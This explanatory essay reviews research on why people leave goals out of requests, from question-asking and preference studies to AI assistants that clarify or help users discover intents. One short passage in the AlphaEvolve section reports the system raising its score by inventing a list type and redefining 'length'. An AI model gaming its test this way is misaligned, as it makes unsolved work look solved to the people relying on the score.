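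Hinting can also work less well than people expect. In one of Flynn and Lake's studies, people seeking help thought a meaningful look would work better than a direct question, while potential helpers said the opposite. A field experiment in *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers* supports the helpers' view. When an experimenter dropped items in the street, 47.1% of passers-by helped if asked, compared with 21.4% if not. Asking made no difference in the same project's lost-letter test, where the request was a note left with the letter.

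People may underestimate how many strangers will agree to a request only when they ask in person. In *Ask in Person*, people who made requests by email overestimated how many would agree. The underestimate is also smaller when people offer money, according to *For a Dollar, Would You…?*. A paying customer typing to a travel company therefore has less reason to fear a refusal than someone stopping a stranger in the street.

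Bohns and Flynn found in *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010) that potential helpers underestimate how much embarrassment stops people from asking for help. Helpers may therefore expect more requests than they get.

All these experiments concern whether people ask for help at all. The Lisbon traveller has already asked, and has no obvious reason to think mentioning a toddler would lead to a refusal. Fear of refusal might make someone ask for less, but these studies didn't measure what people left out of their requests.

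### Answering the goal instead of the words

Listeners can make up for what a question leaves out. Herbert Clark showed this in 1979 by having callers telephone shops. Some asked liquor merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than five dollars. Merchants were more likely to give the actual price if the caller had first said they wanted to buy some bourbon. If the caller had said they had five dollars to spend, a plain yes or no was more common, since that told them whether they had enough money.

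James Allen and Raymond Perrault described in 1980 how a computer could produce such answers. In their example, a passenger asks a railway clerk when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives the time and the platform. The program produces this answer by inferring the passenger's plan. Someone at a station who asks about a departure probably wants to board the train. To do that, they need to know the time and the platform, and they don't seem to know either.

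This works because people at a railway information desk want only a few things, mostly to catch a train or meet one. The clerk can therefore tell that the platform matters without any personal information about the passenger. The same reasoning only partly helps an assistant with the Lisbon request. It can infer that the traveller needs a bed for the weekend and would probably like to know the check-in time, but it can't infer that the traveller is bringing a toddler, since not every traveller does.

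### When do listeners ask back?

Listeners who can't infer the goal can cover several possibilities at once, or ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested when people choose each. Their 125 participants read short scenes, such as a customer in a bar asking "What drinks do you have?", and chose a response. In the bar scene, they could list all the drinks, list only the soft drinks, list only the cocktails, or ask which kind the customer wanted.

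In the experiment, customers were equally likely to want either category of drink or almost certain to want a particular one, and the bar had either two or four drinks in each category. Every participant saw one scene for each of the four combinations.

With eight drinks, participants replied with a question more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted. With only four drinks, uncertainty made them more likely to list every drink but had no clear effect on how often they asked. When there were eight drinks and the customer's taste was fairly obvious, they more often listed only the drinks in the matching category.

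Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with *expected regret*, the amount a listener can expect to lose by answering now instead of first finding out what the customer wants. In their model, listing the right category is worth 1 and listing the wrong one is worth 0. Listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of the long answer. If ε is the probability that the customer wants the less likely category, the listener's best guess has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. A listener who takes the better option therefore has an expected regret of

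R = min(ε, δ)

The probability of asking rises with R:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

Here c is the regret at which the listener is equally likely to ask or answer, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. The researchers' average estimates were τ = 3.60 and c = 0.18. Putting these and their estimates of ε and δ into the formulas gives:

| Situation | ε | δ | Best answer without asking | R | P(ask) |
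|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear, eight drinks | 0.49 | 0.32 | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Goal unclear, four drinks | 0.49 | 0.11 | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Goal fairly clear, eight drinks | 0.17 | 0.32 | List the likely category | 0.17 | 49% |
| Goal fairly clear, four drinks | 0.17 | 0.11 | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

When the menu is short, the listener can easily read out all of it, so not knowing what the customer wants hardly matters. Uncertainty makes a question worthwhile only when the other possible responses have significant drawbacks. The model predicted how often people asked questions more accurately than it predicted their other choices. For example, participants tended to pick whichever category the scene mentioned last, which the model doesn't predict.

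A second experiment, with 120 participants, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to take each of several actions. Going from one cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet added almost nothing. Participants were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

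Unlike the clerk who reads the Lisbon request, people in both experiments could see the gaps they were responding to. They learned from the bar scenes how likely customers were to want each category, and from the kitchen scenes how many cabinets there were. They also chose from a fixed set of responses to imaginary situations, so they didn't risk looking foolish in front of a boss.

### Do people worry about imposing on a machine?

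If people leave out preferences because they don't want to impose, we would expect them to state more of their preferences to a machine, which they can't inconvenience. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns tone.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to assistants built on large language models, which were shorter and more direct. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) likewise found that real users mostly wrote to an assistant in a neutral tone and were seldom polite. But it compared them with simulated users, so it can't show whether the real users would have been more polite to a person.

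People seem to drop some of the politeness when talking to machines, but that doesn't tell us whether they say more about what they want. A message may be shorter because it leaves out "I was wondering if you could possibly", which would support the idea that social concerns matter less with machines. It may also be shorter because it leaves out the price limit, which would count against the idea that social concerns were what kept people from mentioning the price.

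*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found that people's instructions to chatbots are becoming less direct. Indirect forms made up 34.3% of instructions in its 2023 sample and 41.7% in its 2025 sample. The paper argues that users increasingly trust the system to work out what they mean, which is plausible. It also argues that politeness can't be the reason because a chatbot has no face to save, but that doesn't follow. People are also polite out of habit, and *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites research in which people used face-saving moves even with robots.

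An indirect request also doesn't have to leave anything out. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) classifies what people say to a cooking assistant. It counts "Can you show me..." as indirect, although the phrase is as clear as "Show me...".

A better test would give everyone the same trip to plan, but tell half of them that a person will read their request and half that only a machine will. Researchers could count how many people in each group mention the cot and how many mention a tight budget. If embarrassment is the problem, the people writing to a machine should mention the budget more often, with much less difference for the cot. If people hold back because each extra preference makes the favour bigger, those writing to a machine should mention both more often.

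## Why is it easier to recognise what you want than to list it?

Someone can be happy to state every preference and still not mention wanting a quiet street because it didn't come to mind. Writing a request depends on *generation*, producing an item from memory unaided. Answering "does street noise bother you?" only takes *recognition*, judging an item that someone else has supplied. In studies comparing the two, people recognised about twice as many of their own objectives as they listed. It is harder to say how much of that gap comes from memory, low effort, or the list itself.

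### What business students left off their lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, gave 84 MBA students a form about choosing a business school, which they had all already done. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them, on a page with 19 blank lines. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as location and available electives, and ticked the relevant ones. Finally, they marked which ticked objectives matched something they had written, and ranked their top ten.

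The 62 students who filled in the form correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6. Of the ticked objectives, 7.6 matched nothing they had written. Two more studies, one with executive MBA students and one about summer internships, had very similar results:

| | Study 1: business school | Study 2: business school | Study 3: internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
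| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked but missing from the student's own list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Study 3 gave students the best conditions for making a complete list. They were looking for an internship and had a week to think about what they wanted from it. The researchers sent a reminder during the week and encouraged them to consult other people. The students still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked.

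Students were better at thinking of the objectives that mattered most. In Study 1, they missed an average of 1.4 of their top five and 2.6 of the next five. Even so, 71% missed at least one of their top five, and 10% missed the one they ranked first.

Students who rank their objectives straight after comparing the two lists may favour their own ideas, to look competent, or the missed ones, because there were so many. In Study 2, Bond and colleagues therefore waited a week before emailing each student their ten most important objectives to rank. By then, students were less likely to remember which ideas were their own. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. But missed objectives made up nearly 40% of the top tens, so students ranking at random would have put a missed objective first about as often. Either the most important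 of the ten came to mind no more easily than the others, or some students ranked them carelessly.

The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list has separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs and working at a well-known company. A student who wrote "good for my career" could match it to all three, and students were generous in their matching; one matched an enjoyable environment to making networking contacts. But a student who matched it to only one would seem to have missed two objectives, though any careers adviser could infer them. Similarly, a traveller who mentions a toddler but not a cot has left out little, because the need for a cot is easy to infer.

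The paper also describes interviews that Keeney held in the 1990s with 12 executives at Seagate Software, which a disc-drive manufacturer was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered topics such as customers, shareholders and the executive's own ambitions. Keeney then sent each executive a written list to correct and extend. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them (36%), and only one had mentioned more than half. Bond and colleagues say the executives later recognised the rest as relevant, but they approved the combined list as a group, not individually. An executive might agree that an objective suits the company without having it personally.

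### Did they just not try hard enough?

Bond and colleagues reject the explanation that the students stopped after a few objectives because they wanted to get on with something else. They argue that if low effort were the cause, the students who wrote the least should have missed the most, but the correlation between the number of objectives written and the number missed was slightly positive (0.18) and not significant. This argument is weak, because a student who cares about many things will tend both to write more and to miss more. Stronger evidence against low effort is that a week of thinking didn't close the gap.

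The same researchers later found that students could list more than they had. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance with one of six prompts:

| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
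| Warning that people usually miss more than half | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |
| Warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 | 87% |

The students had first listed an average of 6.4 objectives, so the most demanding prompt made their lists about three-quarters longer. Students who had recently chosen an internship listed no more objectives than those who were still looking.

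The plain invitation to review did very little, probably because most students thought they had finished. The warning told them that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with little extra effort. It may have worked by correcting a false belief that the list was complete, or by convincing students who had stopped to save effort that further thought was worthwhile. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

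Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 versus 7.28 out of 9). However, the warning had told them to expect this, which makes the ratings weaker evidence.

Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" is much like the plain invitation to review. The traveller is answering a question, but still has to do most of the work of thinking of what to say.

These experiments show that people produce more complete answers with a master list, but none of them measured whether using one takes less effort. People still have to read 28 items and judge each one. Somebody also has to write the list. Bond and colleagues wrote theirs by brainstorming and talking to earlier students, whereas an assistant writing one for travellers would have to know what they tend to care about.

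### Why a cue helps

Bond and colleagues suggest that people miss some of their objectives because they think too shallowly about the topics they consider and overlook other topics entirely. They had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a master list and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 36% said they hadn't thought enough, 49% said they had focused on only a few things, and 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words.

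People often don't know why something didn't occur to them, so the researchers also looked for signs of narrow thinking in the lists from 2008. They sorted the objectives into four categories and compared the categories in which each student had thought of the most and the fewest. In Study 1, these contained 2.60 and 0.58 objectives on average, whereas an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36.

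But this comparison would show a gap even if objectives came to mind at random, because some categories would end up with more than others by chance. Suppose a student ticks 14 objectives, in categories of four, four, three and three, and had already thought of six of them at random. On average, the category with the most of those six would contain 2.5 and the one with the fewest would contain 0.6, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

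Category headings should help if people think too narrowly, but the results are mixed. Twenty doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added an average of 4.5 objectives to their original 7.25, but some of the increase may be due to having a second chance to list them. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who saw headings from the start wrote an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who started with a blank page. Yet both groups missed an average of 7.9 of the objectives they later ticked, so the headings seem to have made the lists more detailed but not more complete. In the internship experiment, adding headings to the warning made no reliable difference.

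Students who were given examples did worse. Some of the 158 students started with four sample objectives on the page, and on average they missed 10.8 of the objectives they later ticked.

Research on memory helps explain these results. People recall something more easily when they have a *cue*, which is something related to it. In a 1966 experiment by Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone, which Bond and colleagues cite, category names helped people recall the words in those categories. An entry on a master list is an even better cue because the person only has to judge it, not recall it.

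However, people who see part of a list sometimes recall less of the rest, an effect called part-list cueing. Three of the four sample objectives concerned reputation or rankings, which may have kept students thinking about prestige. Similarly, an assistant that asks a traveller "Any preferences, such as a pool or a gym?" may get an answer about facilities but not about sleep.

Trying again can also help. In another of Tulving's experiments, people learning 36 words got stuck, tried again without seeing the list, and recalled many words they had seemed unable to remember. This fits the effect of the warning, which led students to make a proper second attempt.

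These memory experiments used words that participants had just learned. A preference for quiet streets may not be stored the same way, and Bond and colleagues accept that people may construct some objectives from more general knowledge.

### Does the list put ideas into people's heads?

If people work out some objectives on the spot, a master list could create preferences as well as reveal them. A student who has never thought about alumni support may tick it because it sounds like something a sensible applicant would want.

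Bond and colleagues doubt that students ticked extra objectives just to look thorough, because the forms were anonymous and students later rated those objectives highly. In Study 3, students rated their objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking them. The ones they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8. The researchers also added an objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. It averaged only 2.9, so students didn't endorse everything they saw. In all three studies, they also left about half of the master list unticked.

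These checks work better for students who ticked objectives for show than for students who sincerely adopted a suggestion. If the list convinced a student that alumni matter, the student may well still think so five days later. Mentoring was also easy to reject, since few people expect to mentor anyone on a summer internship.

The number of ticks seems to vary too. In the 2010 experiment on choosing a school, students ticked an average of 18.0 objectives on a 28-item list, compared with 13.6 on a similar list in 2008. The two groups of students may have differed, but some people may also tick anything they would quite like to have. Ticking "quiet street" doesn't commit a traveller to giving up a better location. Within the 2010 experiment, though, the number of ticks didn't depend reliably on whether students had started with headings, examples or a blank page.

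A better test would use evidence from before anyone saw a list. If a traveller complained about noise after three earlier trips, the preference clearly already existed. Researchers could also check whether people who see a list are happier with what they choose. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that missing an objective leads to a worse decision.

### A game in which a list can't change the right answer

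*Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) avoids this problem because a computer could calculate how useful each contribution was. The task was a one-player version of Battleship in which three ships (blue, red and purple) were hidden on a grid of 36 squares. Each ship covered two, three or four squares in a line, which allowed about 1.6 million arrangements.

Forty people recruited online saw 18 boards with some squares uncovered. For each board, they typed one question they wanted answered truthfully. The answer had to be a single piece of information, such as a number, a colour, yes or no, or the coordinates of one square.

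The researchers scored each question *x* by its expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the player's uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H[before] − Σ P(d) H[after d]

Here *d* is a possible answer, P(d) is its probability, and H is the entropy of the arrangements that are still possible. Asking "Is the red ship horizontal?" gains 1 bit if the ship is equally likely to lie either way. Asking "How many squares long is the blue ship?" gains log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if all three lengths are equally likely. Asking where the purple ship's top left end lies would gain 4 bits if 16 squares were equally likely. A second score measured how many fewer mistakes a player would make when colouring in the remaining squares after hearing the answer.

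People adapted their questions to the board but rarely produced the best ones. Of the 605 usable questions, almost half (289) were about the size of one or more ships. Only 47 were about the location of part of a ship, although such questions can be especially useful. People produced more informative questions only slightly more often, with an average correlation of 0.16 between a question's information gain and how often people produced it.

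Another 45 people ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with information gain, while how often the first group had produced the same questions had a correlation of −0.04 with it. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to the question they ranked highest and could earn money by colouring the squares correctly. The correlation between rankings and information gain was still 0.87 when the quality of the question affected their pay.

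The contrast between −0.04 and 0.89 probably exaggerates the difference for any one person. The researchers chose six questions that differed widely in quality and popularity, which made the good ones easier to spot. Averaging 45 people's rankings also cancelled out many individual mistakes. Some people in the first group may also have avoided questions about location because "Where is the red ship?" broke the rules.

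Another possibility is that people in the first group made little effort, since they earned 20 cents for any valid question, however useful. Rothe and colleagues reply that the second group also had no bonus for quality and still ranked the questions well. But if inventing a good question takes more effort than spotting one, the same modest motivation could be enough for ranking questions well but not for inventing good ones.

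The game gave every player the same goal, so the study can't show how often people forget their own preferences. It does show that people can be better at recognising what they want than at listing it, even when seeing a list can't change their goal.

### Finding the right word

Someone who has thought of a detail still has to put it into words, and people seldom choose the same word for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied word choice in five areas where people might use a computer. In each area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

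The same researchers had described some of the experiments in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, 48 secretarial and high-school students told an imaginary typist how to correct marked-up text. Two students used the same verb for the same correction only 8% of the time. Even the same student, given two examples of the same sort of correction, used the same verb for both only 34% of the time.

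This was a serious obstacle when computers accepted only particular command words, but it matters much less for an assistant that understands synonyms. People can also make up for an unusual word by adding others. In another experiment from the 1983 paper, students described common objects in about eight words each, without naming them, and other people guessed around 80% of the objects correctly. A traveller who writes "somewhere we can actually sleep" conveys most of what "quiet" would have. So difficulty finding the right word probably explains few unstated goals by itself, although the search adds to the effort of stating a goal.

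Listeners can save speakers some of this work by offering a word, which people readily adopt. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes an experiment in which students typed questions to a simulated computer system. When a student wrote "college", for example, the system might reply "by college, do you mean school?" Students adopted the system's word 94% of the time after a reply like this, and 37% of the time when the system understood their word but used its own in the answer. In a spoken version, the figures were 88% and 58%.

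Swapping "college" for "school" doesn't change what the student wants to know. But a traveller who accepts "family-friendly" because the assistant suggested it may end up in a resort with a children's disco when they only wanted a cot and a quiet street.

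## What if the goal has not been formed yet?

A traveller may say nothing about street noise because they have no view on it yet. They aren't withholding a preference, and more time to type wouldn't produce one. They form it only when they compare a lively hotel near the bars with a dull one up the hill. Librarians noticed something like this long before chatbots, and in 2026 several groups of AI researchers argued that assistants should allow for it. The researchers are probably right about some kinds of task, but much of their evidence also fits people who already had a goal.

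### What librarians noticed

In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels that a question passes through on its way to a librarian. They apply to a weekend away too:

| Level | Taylor's description | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction, probably impossible to put into words | Feeling worn out |
| Conscious need | An ill-defined, rambling description | "Some sort of break, somewhere warm, but not more tiring than staying at home" |
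| Formalized need | A clear statement of the question | "A quiet place in Lisbon where a two-year-old will sleep" |
| Compromised need | The question recast to suit what the system can deliver | "A hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th" |

Someone whose need is still visceral or conscious has not yet fully formed a goal. Someone who has formalized the need and then compromised it has left out things they could have said, to fit their guess about what the library's files could provide. Similarly, a traveller may give an assistant only a city and dates, out of habit, because booking sites ask for those.

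Taylor interviewed librarians and information specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each, and they described simple-looking requests that turned into something else. One request, for a copy of *Aviation Week*, grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another, to check whether a certain place existed, led to a search on rat repellents. One librarian said, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants."

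But the person with the rat problem presumably knew about the rats before walking in. These cases look more like compromised questions than unformed goals. Taylor gave no figures for either, and the four levels came from earlier work, not from the interviews.

Taylor also observed that people often can't define what they want but can explain why they need it. A traveller with no opinion about hotels may still be able to say "we haven't slept properly in months".

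In 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin proposed a reason people can't define what they want. People look things up because of a gap in what they know, and someone who doesn't understand the gap can't say what would fill it. Belkin called this an *anomalous state of knowledge*. For example, someone with an unexplained rash can describe it, but can't ask for an article about the disease without knowing which disease it is.

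When Belkin, Oddy and Brooks published *ASK for Information Retrieval* in 1982, search systems looked for documents that resembled the user's request. They objected that a request may not look much like a useful document, because the person asking doesn't know what the document's author knows. They recorded 27 people, mostly users of a search service at the University of London, talking about their research before a search, and took eight written queries from the service's files. A program linked words that occurred close together, and the researchers sorted the resulting word networks by how tightly connected they were. They judged that matching requests to similar documents would suit only two of the 35 people.

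That result is weaker than it looks. Belkin and colleagues deliberately collected statements about people's work instead of what they hoped to find, so the statements were bound to differ from search requests. A loose network is also an unreliable sign of a vague goal. One student's statement, about a study of the information services of professional institutes, fell in the middle of the five classes. Yet the student ended it by asking for any existing evaluations of such services, which is a clear goal.

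### When the way of asking changes the answer

Decision researchers have better evidence that people sometimes have no settled preference to report. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
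| Riskier bet | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Later the participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safer bet ought to want at least as much money for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They used real money and got the same reversals.

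The usual explanation is that people focus more on the dollar amounts, especially the $16, when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. If they were reporting a stored preference, both methods should have given the same answer. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson made this part of a broader theory, in which people switch between several decision strategies depending on the task and the effort required. A preference that someone works out this way while choosing is called a *constructed preference*.

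The same traveller could give contradictory answers to "How much more would you pay for a quiet street?" and "Which of these two hotels would you rather have?" Neither answer would have to reveal a true preference that the other missed.

People don't make up everything on the spot, though. The two bets were worth almost the same, so a slight shift in attention was enough to tip the choice, but how a question is asked won't change whether the traveller has a toddler. Plott later argued that people discover stable preferences through practice, and reversals became rarer in some experiments where people traded repeatedly. Somebody who has stayed in fifty hotels probably knows what they think about noise, whereas a new parent on a first trip may not.

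### Knowing without being able to say

A preference can also be fully formed but hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this *tacit knowledge*. Polanyi's example was a face, which people can pick out from a thousand others without being able to explain how. Police had found a way round this by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which let them communicate a face they already knew.

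A traveller who turns down hotel after hotel because each one "feels like an airport" may have a consistent taste of this kind, but an assistant could easily assume the traveller has no preference.

Asking such a person to explain themselves might even do harm. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, about fifty students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggested that people choose reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to fit.

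One objection is that disagreeing with experts about jam isn't a mistake. Wilson and other colleagues answered this in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to give reasons before choosing were less happy with their poster a few weeks later.

In follow-up work published in 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating a factual quantity. These experiments were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, asking the traveller "why do you prefer that one?" could lead them to talk about the swimming pool, because a pool is easier to name than an atmosphere. Asking "is anyone travelling with you?" doesn't carry that risk, because it asks for a fact.

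### The Fantasia problem

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants do something similar. People often turn to an assistant while their goal is still abstract. The assistant treats the prompt as a complete instruction and returns a finished essay or plan, having made decisions the person hadn't yet thought about.

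Jo and colleagues give three causes on the human side. People prefer quick results to slow planning. They misjudge what the assistant can do, either expecting it to work out the missing goals or not realising how specific its help could be. Much of what they want is also tacit.

They also describe three ways in which the interaction goes wrong:

- *Premature execution* is doing the task before the person has worked out what they want. The assistant books a hotel in Lisbon for someone who might have decided, after ten minutes' thought, that a cottage by the sea would be more restful.
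- *False satisfaction* is being pleased with a result that turns out badly. Jo and colleagues propose measuring it as the fall in satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date, so a traveller who rates the booking 9 that evening and 5 after the trip would score 4.
- *Anchoring* is getting stuck on the first suggestion. Their proposed measure is how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early output, although that would also be high if the first suggestion was simply good.

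Jo and colleagues mainly object that researchers who train assistants to ask clarifying questions assume the user has a fixed goal and merely failed to state it. They would rather have the assistant work out how far the person's thinking has got and offer help to match. It would ask about the main idea if the person were just starting an essay, and write a draft if they already had a full outline.

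The causes don't support this complaint very well. Impatience and a wrong idea of what the assistant needs can both affect someone who knows exactly what they want, and a tacit goal may already be settled. Some of the paper's examples aren't about unformed goals either. A student who asks an assistant to do a problem set has a clear goal, which is to get it done. Jo and colleagues think this is a bad goal for a student, and they may be right, but they are disagreeing with the student about what is good for the student. They acknowledge that their approach risks paternalism.

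This is a position paper, and its own tests are qualitative. Jo and colleagues wrote prompts about writing, studying and personal advice, gave them to two existing systems, and assessed the replies themselves. CollabLLM, which was trained to collaborate with users, often produced polished answers too early. STaR-GATE, which was trained to question them, asked too many questions, many of them poor. For example, when the user wanted help improving a paragraph from a children's story, it asked about the user's "social life".

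That is a silly question, but we can learn little from it about good ones. The reply that Jo and colleagues would have preferred begins by asking what "improve" means here and how old the readers are. The user in this example writes children's stories for a living and surely knows the readers' age, so the assistant is asking for a detail that the user had but didn't mention.

### Training an assistant to help people find out what they want

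Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the idea into a training method called DiscoverLLM. Real users can't list preferences they haven't formed yet, so the researchers used a language model to simulate users and gave each simulated user a tree of "intents" running from vague to specific.

Suppose a simulated user wants a story, and one tree of their intents runs from "includes an animal" down to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". At first the user knows only that they want an animal, and can say only that. If the assistant writes a story about a pet, or asks directly whether the animal should be a pet, the user discovers that intent and can talk about it from then on. They can discover that they want a cat only after this. Near misses help a little, so after seeing a dog and a hamster the user may begin to realise that they want a cat. An open question such as "what type of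 pet?" doesn't help, because the user doesn't know the answer yet.

The assistant earns a reward for each reply:

R = (intents discovered) − min(λ × max(0, tokens − τ), 1)

Reply length is measured in tokens, which are word fragments. The second part of the formula subtracts up to one point for long replies. In most of the training λ was 0.001 and τ was 250, so a 650-token reply that uncovered two intents earned 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

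Kim and colleagues trained two small open models in this way. In creative writing with simulated users, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovering intents, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model given the same written instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing in technical writing (49.0%, against 49.1% for the plain model). In drawing tasks, telling the untrained Llama to help users discover their intents made it perform worse, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

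The researchers built the simulated users to be unable to answer clarifying questions, so that last result doesn't show how often real people can't answer them and isn't evidence against asking them.

The simulated goals weren't really unformed either. Kim and colleagues made each tree by taking an existing story, article or drawing, listing the specific requirements it met, and making them gradually vaguer. The cat was part of the goal from the start, but the user didn't know about it. The researchers acknowledge that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them, and that their simulated users never change their minds. A traveller whose wish for quiet depends on which hotels they happen to see would have no fixed tree of requirements to discover.

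Kim and colleagues also ran a study with 75 people recruited online. Each person got a poem, story or personal essay to write, picked a topic from a list, and worked with one of three assistants for at least eight turns. They rated the interaction out of 10:

| Assistant | Share who rated the interaction 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B with instructions to help users discover their intents | 72% |
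| Qwen3-8B after DiscoverLLM training | 84% |

With about 25 people per assistant, the gap between 84% and 78% is only one or two people. The comments are more informative. One participant said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", though others found its options overwhelming. The instructed model's suggestions "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", which sounds like someone forming a preference.

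These people were also unusually likely to have unformed goals. Someone paid three pounds to write a poem on a topic from a list probably had no plans for the poem beforehand. The study is some evidence that offering options helps when goals are unformed, but it can't show how common that is.

### Mathematicians who let the AI guess first

People working on their own problems are a better test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, for three months. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score on a test. The user must supply a problem description, a starting program and the test, but an AI helper drafts all three from a short description. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments.

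Some users pasted in a very detailed description, but most began with a light one and expected to refine it. One deliberately spent little time deciding what to ask for, because it seemed "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, meaning that users discover and refine their goals by working with the system.

In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen concludes from the study that people don't know what they want from advanced AI until they have tried several alternatives. The study doesn't quite support this. Before the external mathematicians joined, the researchers had worked with experts inside Google, who usually started with a clear objective, such as packing as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, but lacked a way to express it that AlphaEvolve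 could use.

Nielsen distinguishes three kinds of intent. *Aspirational* intent is the broad ambition, *operational* intent is the criteria for success, and *instrument* intent is the goal in a form the machine can work on. The sphere-packers had only aspirational intent.

In one conversation from the study, a mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The system was making no progress because the score didn't measure how close it was to a solution. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The conversation didn't change the mathematician's goal, but it added a scoring rule that nobody had at the start.

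Other limits became clear only when the system broke them. In one experiment, it raised its score by creating a new type of list and changing what "length" meant. No mathematician would think to rule that out beforehand, but any of them would reject it on sight. They seem to have already had a general preference that the system solve the actual problem, even though they couldn't have listed every way of violating it.

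Letting the AI guess first may also just be less work. The participant who preferred to correct a guess called it easier, and the interface included a quick test, so a bad guess wasted little time. Even someone with a clear goal might let the AI guess first for this reason. The participants' habits may also partly reflect advice from the researchers, who built the tool and helped each participant formulate a first research question.

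### Which goals are hidden, and which are unformed?

Facts and outside limits, such as the toddler or a budget of 300 euros until payday, usually exist before the request. So do the tastes of people who have made the same kind of choice many times. Goals are more likely to be unformed when the task is new to the person, when the result is something creative, or when two things they want conflict. The kind of task is only a rough guide, though. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the user's intent is largely known in coding, unlike in mathematical discovery, but later in the same paper they describe programmers who also refine what they want as they go.

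Even a traveller who knows they want to sleep may never have considered whether a quiet street is worth an extra 40 euros a night or a twenty-minute walk to the centre.

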